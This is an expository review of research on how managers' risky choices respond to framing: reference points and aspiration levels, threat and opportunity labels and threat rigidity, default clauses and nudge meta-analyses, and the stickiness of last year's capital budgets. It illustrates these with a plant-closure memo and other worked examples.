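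A downward shift makes the company poorer as well as putting it further below the line, but the loss of wealth is unlikely to explain the result, because economists usually expect people to take fewer risks as they become poorer, and these managers took more. A larger concern is that the two studies are probably not independent. The 84 managers and the group of 75 held similar positions in the same kinds of European firm, and the amounts involved were on the same scale, so many of them may be the same people.

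In the opening example, the budget should make the gamble most attractive when the gamble's best outcome just meets it. If the budget were €60 million, both plans would miss it, and Payne and colleagues expect the preference for the wider gamble to weaken as the target moves further out of reach.

### When several lines compete

A forecast of €46 million is above last year's result but below the budget, so a manager has more than one reference point for judging it. *The Effect of Multiple Reference Points and Prior Gains and Losses* (Sullivan and Kida, 1995) examines how such reference points, and earlier gains and losses, affect managers' risky decisions. March and the management researcher Zur Shapira proposed that decision-makers switch their attention between two levels, the aspiration level and the survival point, at which performance is so poor that the organisation fails. Managers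 who focus on the aspiration level see a bad year as a gap and take risks to close it, while those who focus on the survival point see it as a step towards failure and become cautious. This would explain why a threat of bankruptcy affected some of the managers Laughhunn and colleagues studied but not others.

The model grew out of interviews with executives. March and Shapira's *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987) drew on earlier studies, including Shapira's conversations with 50 American and Israeli executives. The executives paid little attention to probability estimates, concentrated on critical performance targets and distinguished sharply between taking risks and gambling. When Shapira asked managers how they would evaluate an uncertain prospect, 80% wanted to know the worst outcome or the maximum loss. Payne and colleagues cite a survey of finance chiefs at Fortune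 500 companies, who most often defined a risky investment as one that might not achieve its target rate of return. Executives thus describe risk partly as the chance of missing a target and partly as how bad the worst outcome could be, and a memo can emphasise either.

*What Is Risk to Managers?* (Christoffersen, Holzmeister and Plenborg, 2023) tested such descriptions in an experiment with 4,287 chief executives of small and medium-sized Danish companies. Each executive read about one hypothetical investment, scaled to the size of their company, with randomly drawn figures for a worst, a base and a best case. They then rated how risky and how attractive the investment was, on scales from 1 to 7.

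Risk ratings rose with the size of the investment, the probability of the worst case and the severity of its loss. Higher returns in the base and best cases made the project slightly more attractive but had no detectable effect on risk ratings. All of these effects were small. The largest was 0.17 standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the investment's size.

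The Danish results agree with the interviews about the importance of the worst case, but not about probabilities. The chance of a loss affected the managers' risk ratings at least as much as its severity did. However, the managers seem to have considered the two separately. If they had calculated an expected loss, a severe loss would have raised the rated risk more when it was also likely, and it did not.

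Comparing the division with its budget does not change the money at stake or the worst case, so it could make the gamble more attractive without making it seem less risky. This remains a conjecture because Christoffersen and colleagues did not vary the benchmark.

### What companies do after a bad year

Company records show real decisions about money, often made by top executives, but the evidence from them is mixed on how performance below the aspiration level affects risk-taking. Among earlier studies of firms, Audia and Greve found only six that had detected an effect below that level. In four, falling performance led to more risk-taking, and in the other two it led to less, contrary to prediction.

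Greve's own work illustrates the uncertainty. In a 1998 study of radio broadcasting, he found that worsening results increased risk-taking both above and below the aspiration level, but less below it. In later work, he found no effect below that level.

Audia and Greve suspected that these studies had mixed firms that could survive another loss with firms that could not. They used 178 years of company data from 11 listed Japanese shipbuilders, covering 1974 to 1995, to examine whether the firms expanded their factories. Expansion is clearly risky because shipyards are expensive and specialised, and demand for ships fluctuates widely.

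For all firms together, falling below the historical aspiration level had no clear effect on spending on machinery, but small and large firms reacted in opposite ways. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, a further 10 percentage points of return on equity below the aspiration level lowered the year-end value of machinery by about 7% at the smallest firm, with 538 employees, and raised it by about 30% at the largest, with 78,104. On a broader measure of factory expansion, small firms again held back. Large firms expanded when performance was measured by return on equity, but showed no clear reaction when it was measured by return on assets.

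A large company can absorb several bad years, so its managers can concentrate on the target. A small company is closer to its survival point. Audia and Greve support this reading by finding that expansion increased the debts of small shipbuilders but not those of large ones. A memo reporting the same budget shortfall might therefore encourage the board of a large group to gamble but make the owners of a small supplier more careful.

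Comparison with other shipbuilders had no clear effect on expansion, although comparison with other stations had mattered in Greve's radio study. Audia and Greve's explanation is that radio stations resemble one another, whereas each shipyard has different plant and its managers may see it as unique. If so, a drafter who compares the division with a rival will have little influence on an approver who doesn't accept that the two are comparable. *Self-assessment versus self-improvement motives*, a meta-analysis of 99 studies, argues that a firm's reason for choosing its comparison group affects how it responds to the result.

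Larger reviews have not resolved the disagreement. *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (2021) pooled 113 studies to explain why responses to performance vary so much. *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship* assembled 259 results from 154 studies, most of which had predicted a stronger response to poor performance than to good. The results varied widely, and the evidence was stronger for search (looking for solutions) than for actual change. An approver who reads that a division has missed its budget may therefore be more likely to ask for further options than to approve the boldest one.

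None of this establishes that the shortfall itself causes the risk-taking, because companies do not have good and bad years at random. A firm below its aspiration level may also have an ageing factory, a shrinking market or a new chief executive, any of which could change how much it invests. Audia and Greve controlled for cash flow, orders and industry conditions, but they could not control for every such difference.

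The measures are also disputed. *Disentangling risk* (Kacperczyk, 2015) objects that many studies count acquisitions, alliances and other changes as risk-taking, although change does not always involve risk. *Towards a Multi-Dimensional Perspective of Performance Feedback and Risk Taking* (Hahn and Lehman, 2022) found that researchers differ on whether to relate aspirations to current performance or accumulated wealth, and on whether to measure risk-taking by the willingness to gamble or the amount at stake. In the paper's simulations, these choices led to inconsistent conclusions about a firm's long-term performance and survival. Company records also rarely include the memo, so researchers usually cannot tell from them whether the board was comparing performance with the budget, last year's results or a rival's when it voted.

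### How far a drafter can move the line

Some senior managers do take the line between gain and loss from the wording of a text. Sullivan (1997), in *Corporate Managers' Risky Behavior*, tested 72 chief financial officers, treasurers and other senior financial managers at small and medium-sized manufacturers in New England. In one problem, with the same proportions as the plant memo, a division expected to lose $600,000 in the next quarter. When the options described money saved, 37% chose the gamble, compared with 75% when they described money lost.

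That corresponds to a *d* of about 0.9, well above the usual figure for the disease problem. With only about 36 managers per wording, the true gap could be roughly 17 to 59 percentage points. Even a 17-point gap would mean that seniority in finance does not make people immune to the effect of wording.

Other negative words had less effect on the same managers. When both options involved costs or expenditures instead of losses, about 62% chose the safer one in two of the problems, and they split almost evenly in a third. Sullivan argues that experienced managers assume spending brings in revenue and consider the two together, so they do not treat a cost as a loss. Replacing "profit" with "cost" in a memo still made them somewhat less cautious, since 78% to 88% had chosen the safer option when the figures were profits or revenues.

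An approver may also have a dividing point between gain and loss that the drafter doesn't know about. Harrison, Moritz and Pibernik (2010), in *Characterizing Risk Attitudes of Industrial Managers*, studied 130 managers, most of them in purchasing, at 12 companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Each manager started with €40 and chose between lotteries in 30 pairs, with every outcome presented as a loss from that sum, much as a purchasing manager spends from a budget. Most of the managers played for real money, and the researchers used their choices to estimate which reference point fitted best.

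The best-fitting line between gain and loss was €13, not €40. A manager who lost €20 and kept €20 therefore seems to have counted the result as a €7 gain, although the instructions described it as a loss. Harrison and colleagues conclude that the managers judged the lotteries against an implicit expectation of what they would earn.

They also found that the managers were cautious below €13 and slightly risk-seeking above it, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts. When they assumed a reference point of €40, the predicted pattern appeared, but the model fitted the data less well. Whether these managers count as risk-seeking or cautious over losses therefore depends on the reference point the analyst chooses.

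The €13 estimate is more secure than its interpretation as what the managers expected to earn. Harrison and colleagues inferred the figure from the managers' choices and did not ask them what they expected. As an expectation, €13 would have been pessimistic, since participants earned €31 on average. It could equally be a floor below which the managers felt they would leave with almost nothing, and March and Shapira's concept of a survival point predicts caution near such a floor. On either reading, the €40 in the instructions did not determine what the managers treated as a loss.

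An executive who has spent the year expecting €48 million from the division may likewise measure both plans against that figure, whichever benchmark the memo uses. The drafter probably has more influence when the committee has no figure of its own, as with a proposal to enter a new market or buy an unfamiliar company.

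## Calling an issue a threat or an opportunity

The drafter may call an issue a threat or an opportunity in the subject line, which the committee reads before it compares any forecast with a benchmark.

In 1987, the management researchers Jane Dutton and Susan Jackson defined a threat as a negative situation in which a manager will probably lose something and has little control over events, and an opportunity as a positive one in which the manager will probably gain something and has a fair amount of control. *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2006) quotes their definition. *Strategic Issues*, a systematic review of research on how organisations interpret strategic issues, describes this as the most widely used scheme for classifying them.

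### A claim about control

A reader can turn "saves 2,000 jobs" into "costs 4,000 jobs" by subtraction, but can't calculate "Threat to our manufacturing base" from "Opportunity to renew our manufacturing base". The plant memo gives the odds of each plan, but not how far management can influence them. By Dutton and Jackson's definition, "opportunity" implies that management can influence the odds a fair amount and "threat" implies that it can influence them little. Either claim could be false.

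The claim matters most for Plan B, which has a one-third chance of saving everything. A committee that thinks management can improve those odds, perhaps by negotiating with the unions, will rate the plan more highly. The value formula used earlier for the plant problem makes Plan B the better option under the gain wording once the committee puts its chance of success above about 38%, and Plan A the better option under the loss wording once that chance falls below about 30%. A change of three to five percentage points in the committee's estimate would therefore cancel the effect of the wording.

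Each label implies something about the outcome and about control, and the two can push a decision in opposite directions. "Threat" implies a loss, which makes the gamble more attractive, but also a lack of control, which makes its odds look worse. "Opportunity" implies a gain, which favours the safe plan, and control, which favours the gamble. George and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more willing to bet on subjects they felt they knew well, or when they had an illusion of control, although their real control was no greater.

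An approver who changes plans because an issue is labeled a "threat" or an "opportunity" can argue that the label gave information about how much control the company had, unless the committee already knew this.

Dutton and Jackson also expected people who have accepted a label to assume that any missing information fits it. Gooding (1989), in *Structuring Strategic Problems*, explains this with the concept of a schema, organised knowledge that people use to fill in what they cannot observe with what they expect. Someone who decides that a white bird on a lake is a swan will assume that it has large wings, even while they are folded. A committee that has accepted the label "threat" may likewise assume that a sales figure missing from the memo is bad.

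### What managers associate with the words

In *Discerning Threats and Opportunities*, Jackson and Dutton (1988) tested whether managers use the words this way by asking general managers and strategic planners which features they associated with each. The features in the 1987 definition distinguished threats from opportunities best. Other features, such as being a major issue, applied to both, and some were typical of only one. Jackson and Dutton concluded that threats and opportunities are not necessarily opposite ends of one scale, so a committee could see the same issue as both.

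They then gave business school alumni eight short scenarios and varied the features in each. The alumni tended to choose the label, threat or opportunity, that matched an issue's features. The effect was stronger in some scenarios than in others. Gooding points out that the issues always appeared in the same order, so the difference could have come from either the issue or its position.

Across the two studies, managers were more sensitive to the features of threats than to those of opportunities, which Jackson and Dutton call a threat bias. A few worrying facts could therefore undermine a memo headed "opportunity" more easily than a few encouraging facts could undermine one headed "threat". Because Jackson and Dutton varied the facts and let participants choose the label, the studies show that the words have a fairly stable meaning among managers, but not what an approver does after reading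 one of them.

### Threat rigidity

A well-known prediction of what the approver will do predates the definition. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that individuals, groups and organisations all become more rigid under threat. Amabile and Conti (1999), who studied a company that was cutting jobs, summarise the theory's definition of a threat, which does not mention control, as an external event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests.

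According to Staw and colleagues, when an organisation faces a threat, its people take in less information, from fewer sources, and a smaller group near the top makes the decisions. Both changes push the organisation towards the response it has practised most. The three researchers based this argument on a review of earlier work, such as experiments on stress in individuals, and collected no new data.

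Prospect theory predicts that people who expect a loss will take more risks. George and colleagues add that potential losses make people search harder for new solutions. Threat-rigidity theory predicts instead that people under threat search less and keep to what they know. Calling an issue a threat could therefore make a committee either bolder or more cautious.

The two theories conflict partly over the meaning of "risk". In prospect theory, the risky plan is the one with the wider spread of outcomes, whereas threat rigidity concerns departures from habit. Suppose the car manufacturer has met every earlier downturn by keeping its plants open and waiting for demand to recover, and Plan B repeats that response. Both theories then predict a preference for Plan B. If the company has always closed plants early, their predictions differ, because Plan A is the familiar response. A drafter would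 need to know the company's history to tell which case applies.

Evidence from real organisations is mixed. Gooding describes a 1982 study by Alan Meyer of hospitals during a doctors' strike. One administrator saw the strike as a crisis and tried to sit it out, and the hospital lost a lot of money. Another called it a "good experiment" and quickly changed how the hospital worked, and it made a profit. This fits threat rigidity, but Meyer did not assign the administrators their views, so the second hospital may have done better because it was better prepared. Dutton's 1986 study of five issues in one organisation found that decision-makers centralised authority during crises, as the theory predicts. But they also devoted more resources to crises and produced more explanations of their causes, which is hard to reconcile with the theory's prediction that threats restrict the use of information.

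### Loss of money and loss of control

Scott Highhouse and Payam Yüce suggested in 1996 that researchers should ask whether people see the risky act itself as a threat or an opportunity. A committee that expects to lose 4,000 jobs may see the situation as a threat but Plan B as its only chance to escape it. A committee that considers 2,000 jobs already saved may see Plan B as a threat to those jobs. People could then avoid whatever they find threatening and still gamble when they face a loss. The drafter therefore can't tell from a subject line about the manufacturing base how the committee will see Plan B. The explanation is also too flexible to predict much unless someone measures how the committee sees the gamble before it votes.

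Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001), in *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, distinguished the threats studied in prospect theory from those studied in threat rigidity research. George and colleagues explain that prospect theory experiments usually involve losing money or lives at known odds, while threat rigidity research concerns chaotic situations in which nobody knows the odds or which actions would help. A likely loss of resources should therefore encourage risk-taking, and a loss of control should encourage caution. In the 2001 study, threats had the effects that earlier research predicted, but opportunities did not. A drafter therefore has less basis for predicting the effect of calling an issue an "opportunity" than of calling it a "threat".

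George and colleagues illustrate the distinction with published cases. A university that might lose funding adopted new budgeting practices, while activist organisations that wanted to keep control adopted the structures their supporters expected. The cases come from studies with other aims, so they do not test the distinction.

Threats to resources and threats to control often occur together. Earlier studies of how managers interpret events found correlations of 0.50 to 0.56 between the two dimensions, but each explains only about 25% to 31% of the variation in the other. Some managers who expect to lose money still feel in control, but many do not, and they can't tell from the word "threat" alone which danger the drafter means. George and colleagues also accept that when both the uncertainty and the possible loss are extreme, prospect theory's predictions come closer to those of threat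 rigidity.

Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of American newspapers suggests that a perceived threat can make the same company more willing to spend money and more rigid in how it spends it. When managers saw digital media as a serious threat, they found it easier to commit money to online ventures, but they ran the new sites much like printed newspapers. An approver who reads "threat" might therefore agree to a larger budget but insist on familiar methods and tight central control. However, Gilbert studied companies in real danger, so his findings do not isolate the effect of the word "threat".

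In *Old Habits Die Hard*, a review of research on threat rigidity, DeBode and Mazzei (2025) still call on researchers to clarify which threats make organisations rigid and under what conditions.

### How managers adopt a frame and when they change it

Approvers may also form their own view of an issue from the facts. In an example from Gooding, a competitor's promotional campaign can look like an attack on the firm's sales or a boost to demand for the whole industry. Managers who see an attack might cut prices, while those who see a boost might propose a joint campaign.

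Gooding tested 180 managers at 98 car-parts suppliers on a strategic scenario. He studied opportunity and threat as frames for conditions outside the company, and strength and weakness as frames for conditions inside it. Some managers received data that pointed clearly to one frame, and others received ambiguous data.

The data largely determined whether the managers framed an issue as a threat or an opportunity, especially when the data pointed to probable gains or losses. The frame a manager adopted had no detectable connection with the one that came most readily to mind. The adopted frame then influenced which corporate strategies the managers recommended from a list of 11, which included developing new products, diversifying and liquidating the business.

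When Gooding later gave the managers data that contradicted their first impression, they were more likely to change frames and reinterpret the original facts if those facts had been ambiguous. He reasoned that ambiguous facts already fit a second frame, so a manager can adopt it without rejecting any of them, whereas clear facts fit only one frame, so the new data have to outweigh them.

If a label works in the same way, a drafter will struggle to persuade readers that a forecast of heavy losses is an "opportunity". The label should have more influence when the proposal is ambiguous, but contrary data should also reverse that influence more easily. A committee that votes after reading one memo may not see such data until the money is spent. However, Gooding varied the facts, not the label, and left control out of his definitions of threat and opportunity. His results therefore provide little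 evidence about the claim that distinguishes these labels from gain-loss wording.

### Whether a drafter can predict the direction

Two experiments from the 1980s, both described by Gooding, varied the label more directly. James Fredrickson (1985) gave business students and upper-middle-level executives a case with added paragraphs that presented the situation as either a problem or an opportunity. Students who read the problem version recommended a more thorough planning process and more participation by outsiders. The executives noticed the difference, but it had no significant effect on their recommendations. Dean Tjosvold (1984) presented an issue to managers as a crisis, a challenge or a minor matter. Managers given the crisis version were less open to their subordinates' views than those given the challenge version.

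Tjosvold's result fits threat rigidity, but Fredrickson's students moved in the opposite direction. The results may differ because "problem" is a milder word than "crisis". Both experiments concerned how people would reach a decision and whom they would consult, so neither shows whether a threat label makes an approver more likely to choose a gamble.

A drafter therefore cannot reliably predict from the word "threat" alone whether the approver will become bolder or more cautious. The prediction improves if the drafter also knows whether the committee fears losing money or losing control, and which plan is closer to what the company usually does. The evidence is somewhat better that a word such as "crisis" will lead the approver to consult fewer people. To steer the committee towards Plan B, a drafter would do better to write "costs 4,000 jobs", because the effect of that wording on risky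 choices is much better established.

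## Defaults and the pull of last year's budget

A drafter can affect the outcome without changing any description in the plant memo by adding the default clause, under which management carries out Plan A unless the committee decides by Friday. If the committee does nothing, two of the three plants then close, whereas without the clause all three would stay open for the time being.

A default therefore differs from the status quo, which is the arrangement that already exists. The two usually coincide, because most proposals lapse unless someone approves them. The Friday clause separates them by making a change the default. *How to put your money where your strategy is* (Hall, Lovallo and Musters, 2012) describes a similar rule at Exxon Mobil under chief executive Lee Raymond. Each year the planning team had to identify 3% to 5% of the company's assets for possible sale, and a division could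 keep a listed asset only by presenting a convincing plan to turn it around.

Status quo bias means preferring the current arrangement more than its merits and the costs of change justify. *Loss Helps People Make More Rational Decisions* (Yu, 2024) treats it as another name for default bias. For a committee reading the Friday clause, however, status quo bias would favour keeping the plants open, while default bias would favour letting Plan A go ahead.

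### Why people stay with a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) discusses three possible reasons people stick with a default: effort, implied endorsement and a sense of already owning it.

Accepting a default takes less work than changing it. A director who wants to stop Plan A before Friday must read the file, write an objection and perhaps suggest another plan. Whoever sets the default can make objecting easier or harder. In Chile, people who did not want to donate their organs could at first opt out by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but the government later required a notarised statement.

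People may also take a default as advice. Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein argued in 2006 that defaults are a form of information leakage because they reveal what the person who set them thinks others should do. The committee might reason that management would not have scheduled Plan A for Friday unless it thought the plan was sound. This inference depends on trust, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had designed the choice.

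The third explanation is that people treat the default as something they already have and see any alternative as giving it up. Suppose a company must choose between two software suppliers, North, which would save €3 million a year in licence fees, and South, which would save €4 million a year in staff time. South is better by €1 million. But if North is the default, a committee that already counts the €3 million as its own will see South as a loss of €3 million in fees and a gain of €4 million in time. In the value formula used for the plant problem, a gain must be about 2.5 times as large as a loss (2.25 to the power of 1/0.88) to outweigh it, so the committee stays with North, just as it would stay with South if South were the default.

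This calculation assumes the committee weighs fees and staff time separately. A finance director who first adds them up sees a gain of €1 million and switches to South.

Probably only two of these mechanisms apply to the Friday clause. Objecting takes effort, and the clause gives the committee a hint of what management wants. But the committee is unlikely to see the closure as something it already has, because all three plants are still running. All three mechanisms could apply to a supplier contract that renews unless the committee cancels it.

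### What opt-in and opt-out studies find

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons with 73,675 participants. In each, some people received an option unless they opted out, and others received it only if they opted in. Making the option the default raised its uptake by an average of *d* = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). When the choice was a plain yes or no, the default raised uptake by an average of 27 percentage points.

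They consider this much larger than the effect of gain-loss wording, but they compare it with Kühberger's 1998 average. The difference may be small compared with the later estimates of 0.5 to 0.6.

The results also varied widely. Of the 58 effects, 46 were clearly positive, ten were indistinguishable from zero and two were clearly negative. A rough calculation from the confidence interval suggests that the effect in a new setting could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 1.8. The number of participants makes the evidence look broader than it is, because 41,952 of them were in a single experiment on German households' electricity contracts.

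In the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, defaults worked better in consumer choices and apparently worse in environmental ones. They suggest that people may hold firmer views about the environment than about what they buy. If so, a default should have little influence on a director who has opposed plant closures for years, and more on one with no opinion about the proposal. The meta-analysis mainly covered consumer, environmental and health choices, and an executive's approval of an investment doesn't fit well into any of these categories.

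To compare the three mechanisms, two trained raters read how each study presented its default and judged which mechanisms were likely to matter. Defaults that seemed to convey an endorsement had larger effects, by about 0.32 for each point on a scale from 0 to 2. Defaults that participants probably saw as the existing arrangement had effects about 0.31 larger than the rest, although this result weakened in a stricter analysis. Effects did not differ with the ratings for effort.

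This is weak evidence against effort as an explanation for default effects. Few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out, and the raters could only guess what participants had thought. Even after Jachimowicz and colleagues accounted for all these factors, most of the variation between studies remained unexplained.

Some defaults backfire. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, cite a study of parents deciding whether their sons should have the vaccine against human papillomavirus. Acceptance was 52% when vaccination was the default and 75% when it was not. They also cite a study of consumer products in which defaults backfired among sceptical buyers. Such reversals can occur because a default implies a recommendation, and people who distrust the person making a recommendation may treat it as a warning. A committee that already suspects management of wanting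 to close plants might object to Plan A because of the Friday clause.

### How much survives a correction for publication bias

Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that publication bias had inflated their average. Correcting for eight apparently missing studies with large effects raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. They advise caution because such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

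The wider literature gives more reason for doubt. Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change to how a choice is set up that doesn't forbid any option or significantly change the financial incentives. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average effect of *d* = 0.43. It estimated that this average would fall to 0.31 if publication bias were moderate and to 0.08 if it were severe.

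Three replies appeared in the same journal in July 2022. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) combined several correction methods and obtained an average effect of 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three other methods and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2022) found that the distribution of effects looked cut off at the lower end, probably because of publication bias. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) described a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses in which a correction again left an average effect indistinguishable from zero.

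These averages cover all nudges, and defaults may well be stronger than most. Maier and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.12 for nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults. The data were compatible with anything from no effect to 0.43, and the estimate rose to 0.23 when they kept only the most precise result from each study. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an average of 0.58 for defaults alone, but that average comes from only 14 effects and has a confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.00.

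Szaszi and colleagues exempt defaults from their scepticism, but their evidence is the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so the exemption adds no independent support. Two of the reply's co-authors give further reasons in Gelman's blog post *The real problem of that nudge meta-analysis* (2022). Daniel Goldstein, who had published well-known work on organ donation defaults, calls default effects some of the biggest in the field. David Yeager points out that a default often has to influence only one decision, whereas a message on an energy bill has to change what people do every evening. Approving a plant closure is also a single decision, so by his argument a default could matter a good deal there.

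Data Colada dismisses both the raw and the corrected nudge averages as meaningless. In any case, an average over energy bills and pension forms is a poor guide to how a Friday clause will affect an executive committee. Defaults probably have an effect, but the estimate of 0.68 may be too high, and nobody can say by how much.

### Deadlines and crowded agendas

White and colleagues suspected that defaults work mainly on people in a hurry. In a series of online experiments, participants in the United States could give a 10-cent bonus to charity. The default was to donate for some participants and not to donate for others. Some had two seconds to decide, and the rest had as long as they liked. The table shows the share who donated across all the experiments, which had 2,359 participants in total.

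| Time to decide | Donating is the default | Keeping the money is the default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seconds | 78% | 33% | 45 points |
| No limit | 61% | 51% | 10 points |

The 10-point gap appeared only when White and colleagues pooled their data. In each of the four main experiments, the default had no statistically significant effect on people who could take their time.

A two-second limit may encourage people to rely on the default, but some people may also have kept the preselected option because the page moved on before they clicked on the other one. In the largest experiment, the gap was 46 points among those who knew about the limit and 65 points among those who did not. White and colleagues suggest that a visible deadline prompted people to correct for the default. People without a warning may also have run out of time more often, although they did not report feeling less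 able to respond.

A board has minutes rather than seconds to decide, so it is more like the participants in two earlier studies that White and colleagues describe. In one, people chose between light bulbs, and the default had the same effect on those who took about 20 seconds as on those who took about a minute. In the other, about hotel amenities, the researchers advised some people to spend at least a minute. The advice didn't change the effect of the default, but it also hardly changed how long people took, which was four and a half to five minutes with or without it.

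Suppose a board has 20 items for a four-hour meeting and spends an hour on each of three. The other 17 share the last hour, or about three and a half minutes each. White and colleagues' participants had much less time than that, and there is little evidence that a default would have an unusually strong effect on directors who give an item even three and a half minutes.

The greater danger is that the board never reaches an item, and a default clause would take effect without anyone having considered the proposal, much as a preselected donation could go through when the two seconds ran out. Many boards also use a consent agenda, a list of routine items that they approve in a single vote unless a director asks to discuss one. Placing a proposal on that list makes approval the default. It also makes objecting harder, since a director who asks for a discussion holds up everyone else.

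Sending the memo two weeks early helps only if directors use the time. In a study of an American pension plan, 86% of new employees joined when enrolment was automatic, compared with 50% when they had to sign up themselves. White and colleagues classify this as a decision people usually have a long time to make, yet the default had a large effect. Many employees may have had weeks to think about their pension without doing so.

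### An inheritance already invested

In the Friday clause, the default and the status quo favor opposite choices. In annual budgets they usually coincide, because the spending plan that continues if nobody reopens it is the company's existing one. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, who introduced the term "status quo bias" in 1988, ran the classic experiments on such situations.

In "Status Quo Bias in Decision Making" (1988), William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave hypothetical decisions to participants, mostly students. In one problem, participants had inherited a large sum from a great-uncle and could put it into shares in a moderately risky company, shares in a riskier one, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some read that they had inherited cash, so none of the options was the status quo. Others read that the great-uncle had already invested much of the money in one of the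 four. Across the experiments, an option tended to attract more people when it was the existing arrangement. This advantage grew with the number of alternatives, so a drafter who adds options to a memo may make the committee more likely to leave things as they are.

Participants read that taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant, which removed the most obvious sensible reason for leaving the money where it was. But an heir could still reason that the great-uncle might have known something about the shares. That heir would be treating the existing investment as an endorsement, as a new chief executive might treat a predecessor's budget.

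Attachment to the default may also depend on recent experience. Yu found that people who had just experienced a loss showed about half as much default bias as people who had just experienced a gain, which he attributes to more careful thinking. If that held for companies, a bad year would make executives less attached to last year's budget, contrary to threat-rigidity theory. Yu's evidence comes from a master's thesis with a single experiment on this bias, so it does little to challenge the theory.

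### Capital budgets that barely move

Hall and colleagues examined how 1,616 listed American companies divided their capital spending among business units between 1990 and 2005. The correlation between one year's allocation and the next averaged 0.92. In a third of the sample it was 0.99, so these units received almost exactly what they had the year before.

Budgets can change more than a correlation of 0.92 suggests. Suppose three units receive €100 million, €40 million and €10 million one year, then €90 million, €55 million and €5 million the next. The middle unit's budget has risen by more than a third and the smallest unit's has halved, yet the correlation is about 0.96, mainly because the largest unit is still the largest. The figure of 0.99 leaves less room for change.

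Hall and colleagues conclude that most companies almost certainly shift too little capital. The third of companies that shifted the most earned shareholders an average of 10.2% a year, compared with 7.8% for the third that shifted the least. Over 15 years, the higher return would leave shareholders with about 40% more. But companies with better opportunities have more reason to move money and would probably earn more anyway. The article also comes from McKinsey, which sells strategy advice.

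Their most direct evidence on executives comes from a business game in which several groups of senior executives divided a capital budget among the businesses of a fictitious company. All of them received the same forecasts of growth and returns, and half also saw how the company had divided its budget the year before. Executives without this information allocated the money broadly in line with the forecasts. Those who had it stayed much closer to the previous year's allocation, which had little to do with future returns.

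Hall and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency of a number to influence people's later judgments even when it is irrelevant. They add that loss aversion makes it painful for managers to give up resources, and that last year's figure is easy to justify. Career risk and the difficulty of closing real factories can't explain the result, because the players faced neither. Some may have assumed that last year's planners knew something the forecasts left out. Hall and colleagues do not report how many executives took part or how large the difference was, so the game is suggestive but hard to compare with other studies.

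### A lean towards equal shares

In 2011, David Bardolet, Craig Fox and Dan Lovallo used company records and experiments to argue that managers also lean towards dividing capital equally among business units. If they do, a unit's budget depends partly on how the company divides itself into units.

Suppose a company has €120 million to invest and three units: cars, vans and parts. On their merits, they deserve €70 million, €30 million and €20 million. Equal shares would be €40 million each. If the committee settles halfway between merit and equality, parts receives €30 million. Now suppose the drafter lists parts as two units, brakes and batteries, each of which deserves €10 million. An equal share falls to €30 million, and the same compromise gives each of them €20 million. Together they receive €40 million instead of €30 million, though only the way the units are listed has changed.

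A budget can also seem resistant to change because managers lean towards dividing it equally among units. If the list of units stays the same from year to year, so do the equal shares, even if nobody looks at last year's figures.

### Good reasons for a stable budget

A company may also keep its budget stable because moving money is expensive. Suppose it could gain €300,000 a year by shifting €10 million from a unit that earns 8% to one that earns 11%. If the shift means stopping work on a half-built production line at a cost of €2 million, the company would need almost seven years to recover that cost, and a committee that leaves the money in place may be right. Hall and colleagues accept that high switching costs or a lack of better uses for the money can justify a stable budget.

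Long projects have a similar effect. If a company starts new factories at a steady rate, and each takes five years to build and costs the same each year, about 80% of next year's spending is already committed. Even if a committee reassigned all the remaining 20%, the budget would still be much like the last one. Companies in capital-intensive industries often commit money more than five years ahead, according to Hall and colleagues.

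Internal bargaining can keep a budget stable even if everyone judges the figures correctly. The head of a unit that receives less than last year looks weak, so unit heads resist cuts that would benefit the company as a whole. One chief executive told Hall and colleagues that he would not "play Robin Hood". Leaving the budget alone may be a reasonable way for him to avoid a fight, but it reduces shareholders' returns.

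Some of Hall and colleagues' results help separate these explanations. Companies that shifted little capital entered new businesses and sold whole units about as often as companies that shifted a lot, but they moved far less money between existing units. If the cost of change were the main obstacle, they should also have sold whole businesses less often, since that is a more drastic step. The pattern fits bargaining better, because moving money between existing units creates a loser who still takes part in budget decisions. It also fits attachment to last year's figures, which a new business does not have.

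Another result favours adjustment costs as an explanation. Over periods of less than three years, companies that moved more capital earned lower shareholder returns than their more stable peers, as expected if change is expensive at first and pays off later. Hall and colleagues suggest instead that investors may be slow to trust large shifts.

At one consumer goods company with 40 brands, average spending over the previous years accounted for 87% of the variation in the brands' 2010 advertising budgets. Long construction projects cannot explain this, because a company can usually redirect advertising more quickly than a half-built factory. But the figure does not establish a bias either, because big brands usually remain big and need more advertising.

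Better evidence would come from cases where the explanations make different predictions. A group with many budget committees could randomly choose which ones get a table that includes last year's allocation. It could also vary how many rows the table has without changing who runs each unit.

| Explanation | The table omits last year's figures | The table lists one unit as two |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment to last year's figures | Budgets follow the forecasts more closely | Little change |
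| Lean towards equal shares | Little change | The divided unit receives more |
| Adjustment costs and long projects | Little change if the memo still lists costs and commitments | Little change |
| Internal bargaining | Little change, since unit heads remember their own figures | Little change |

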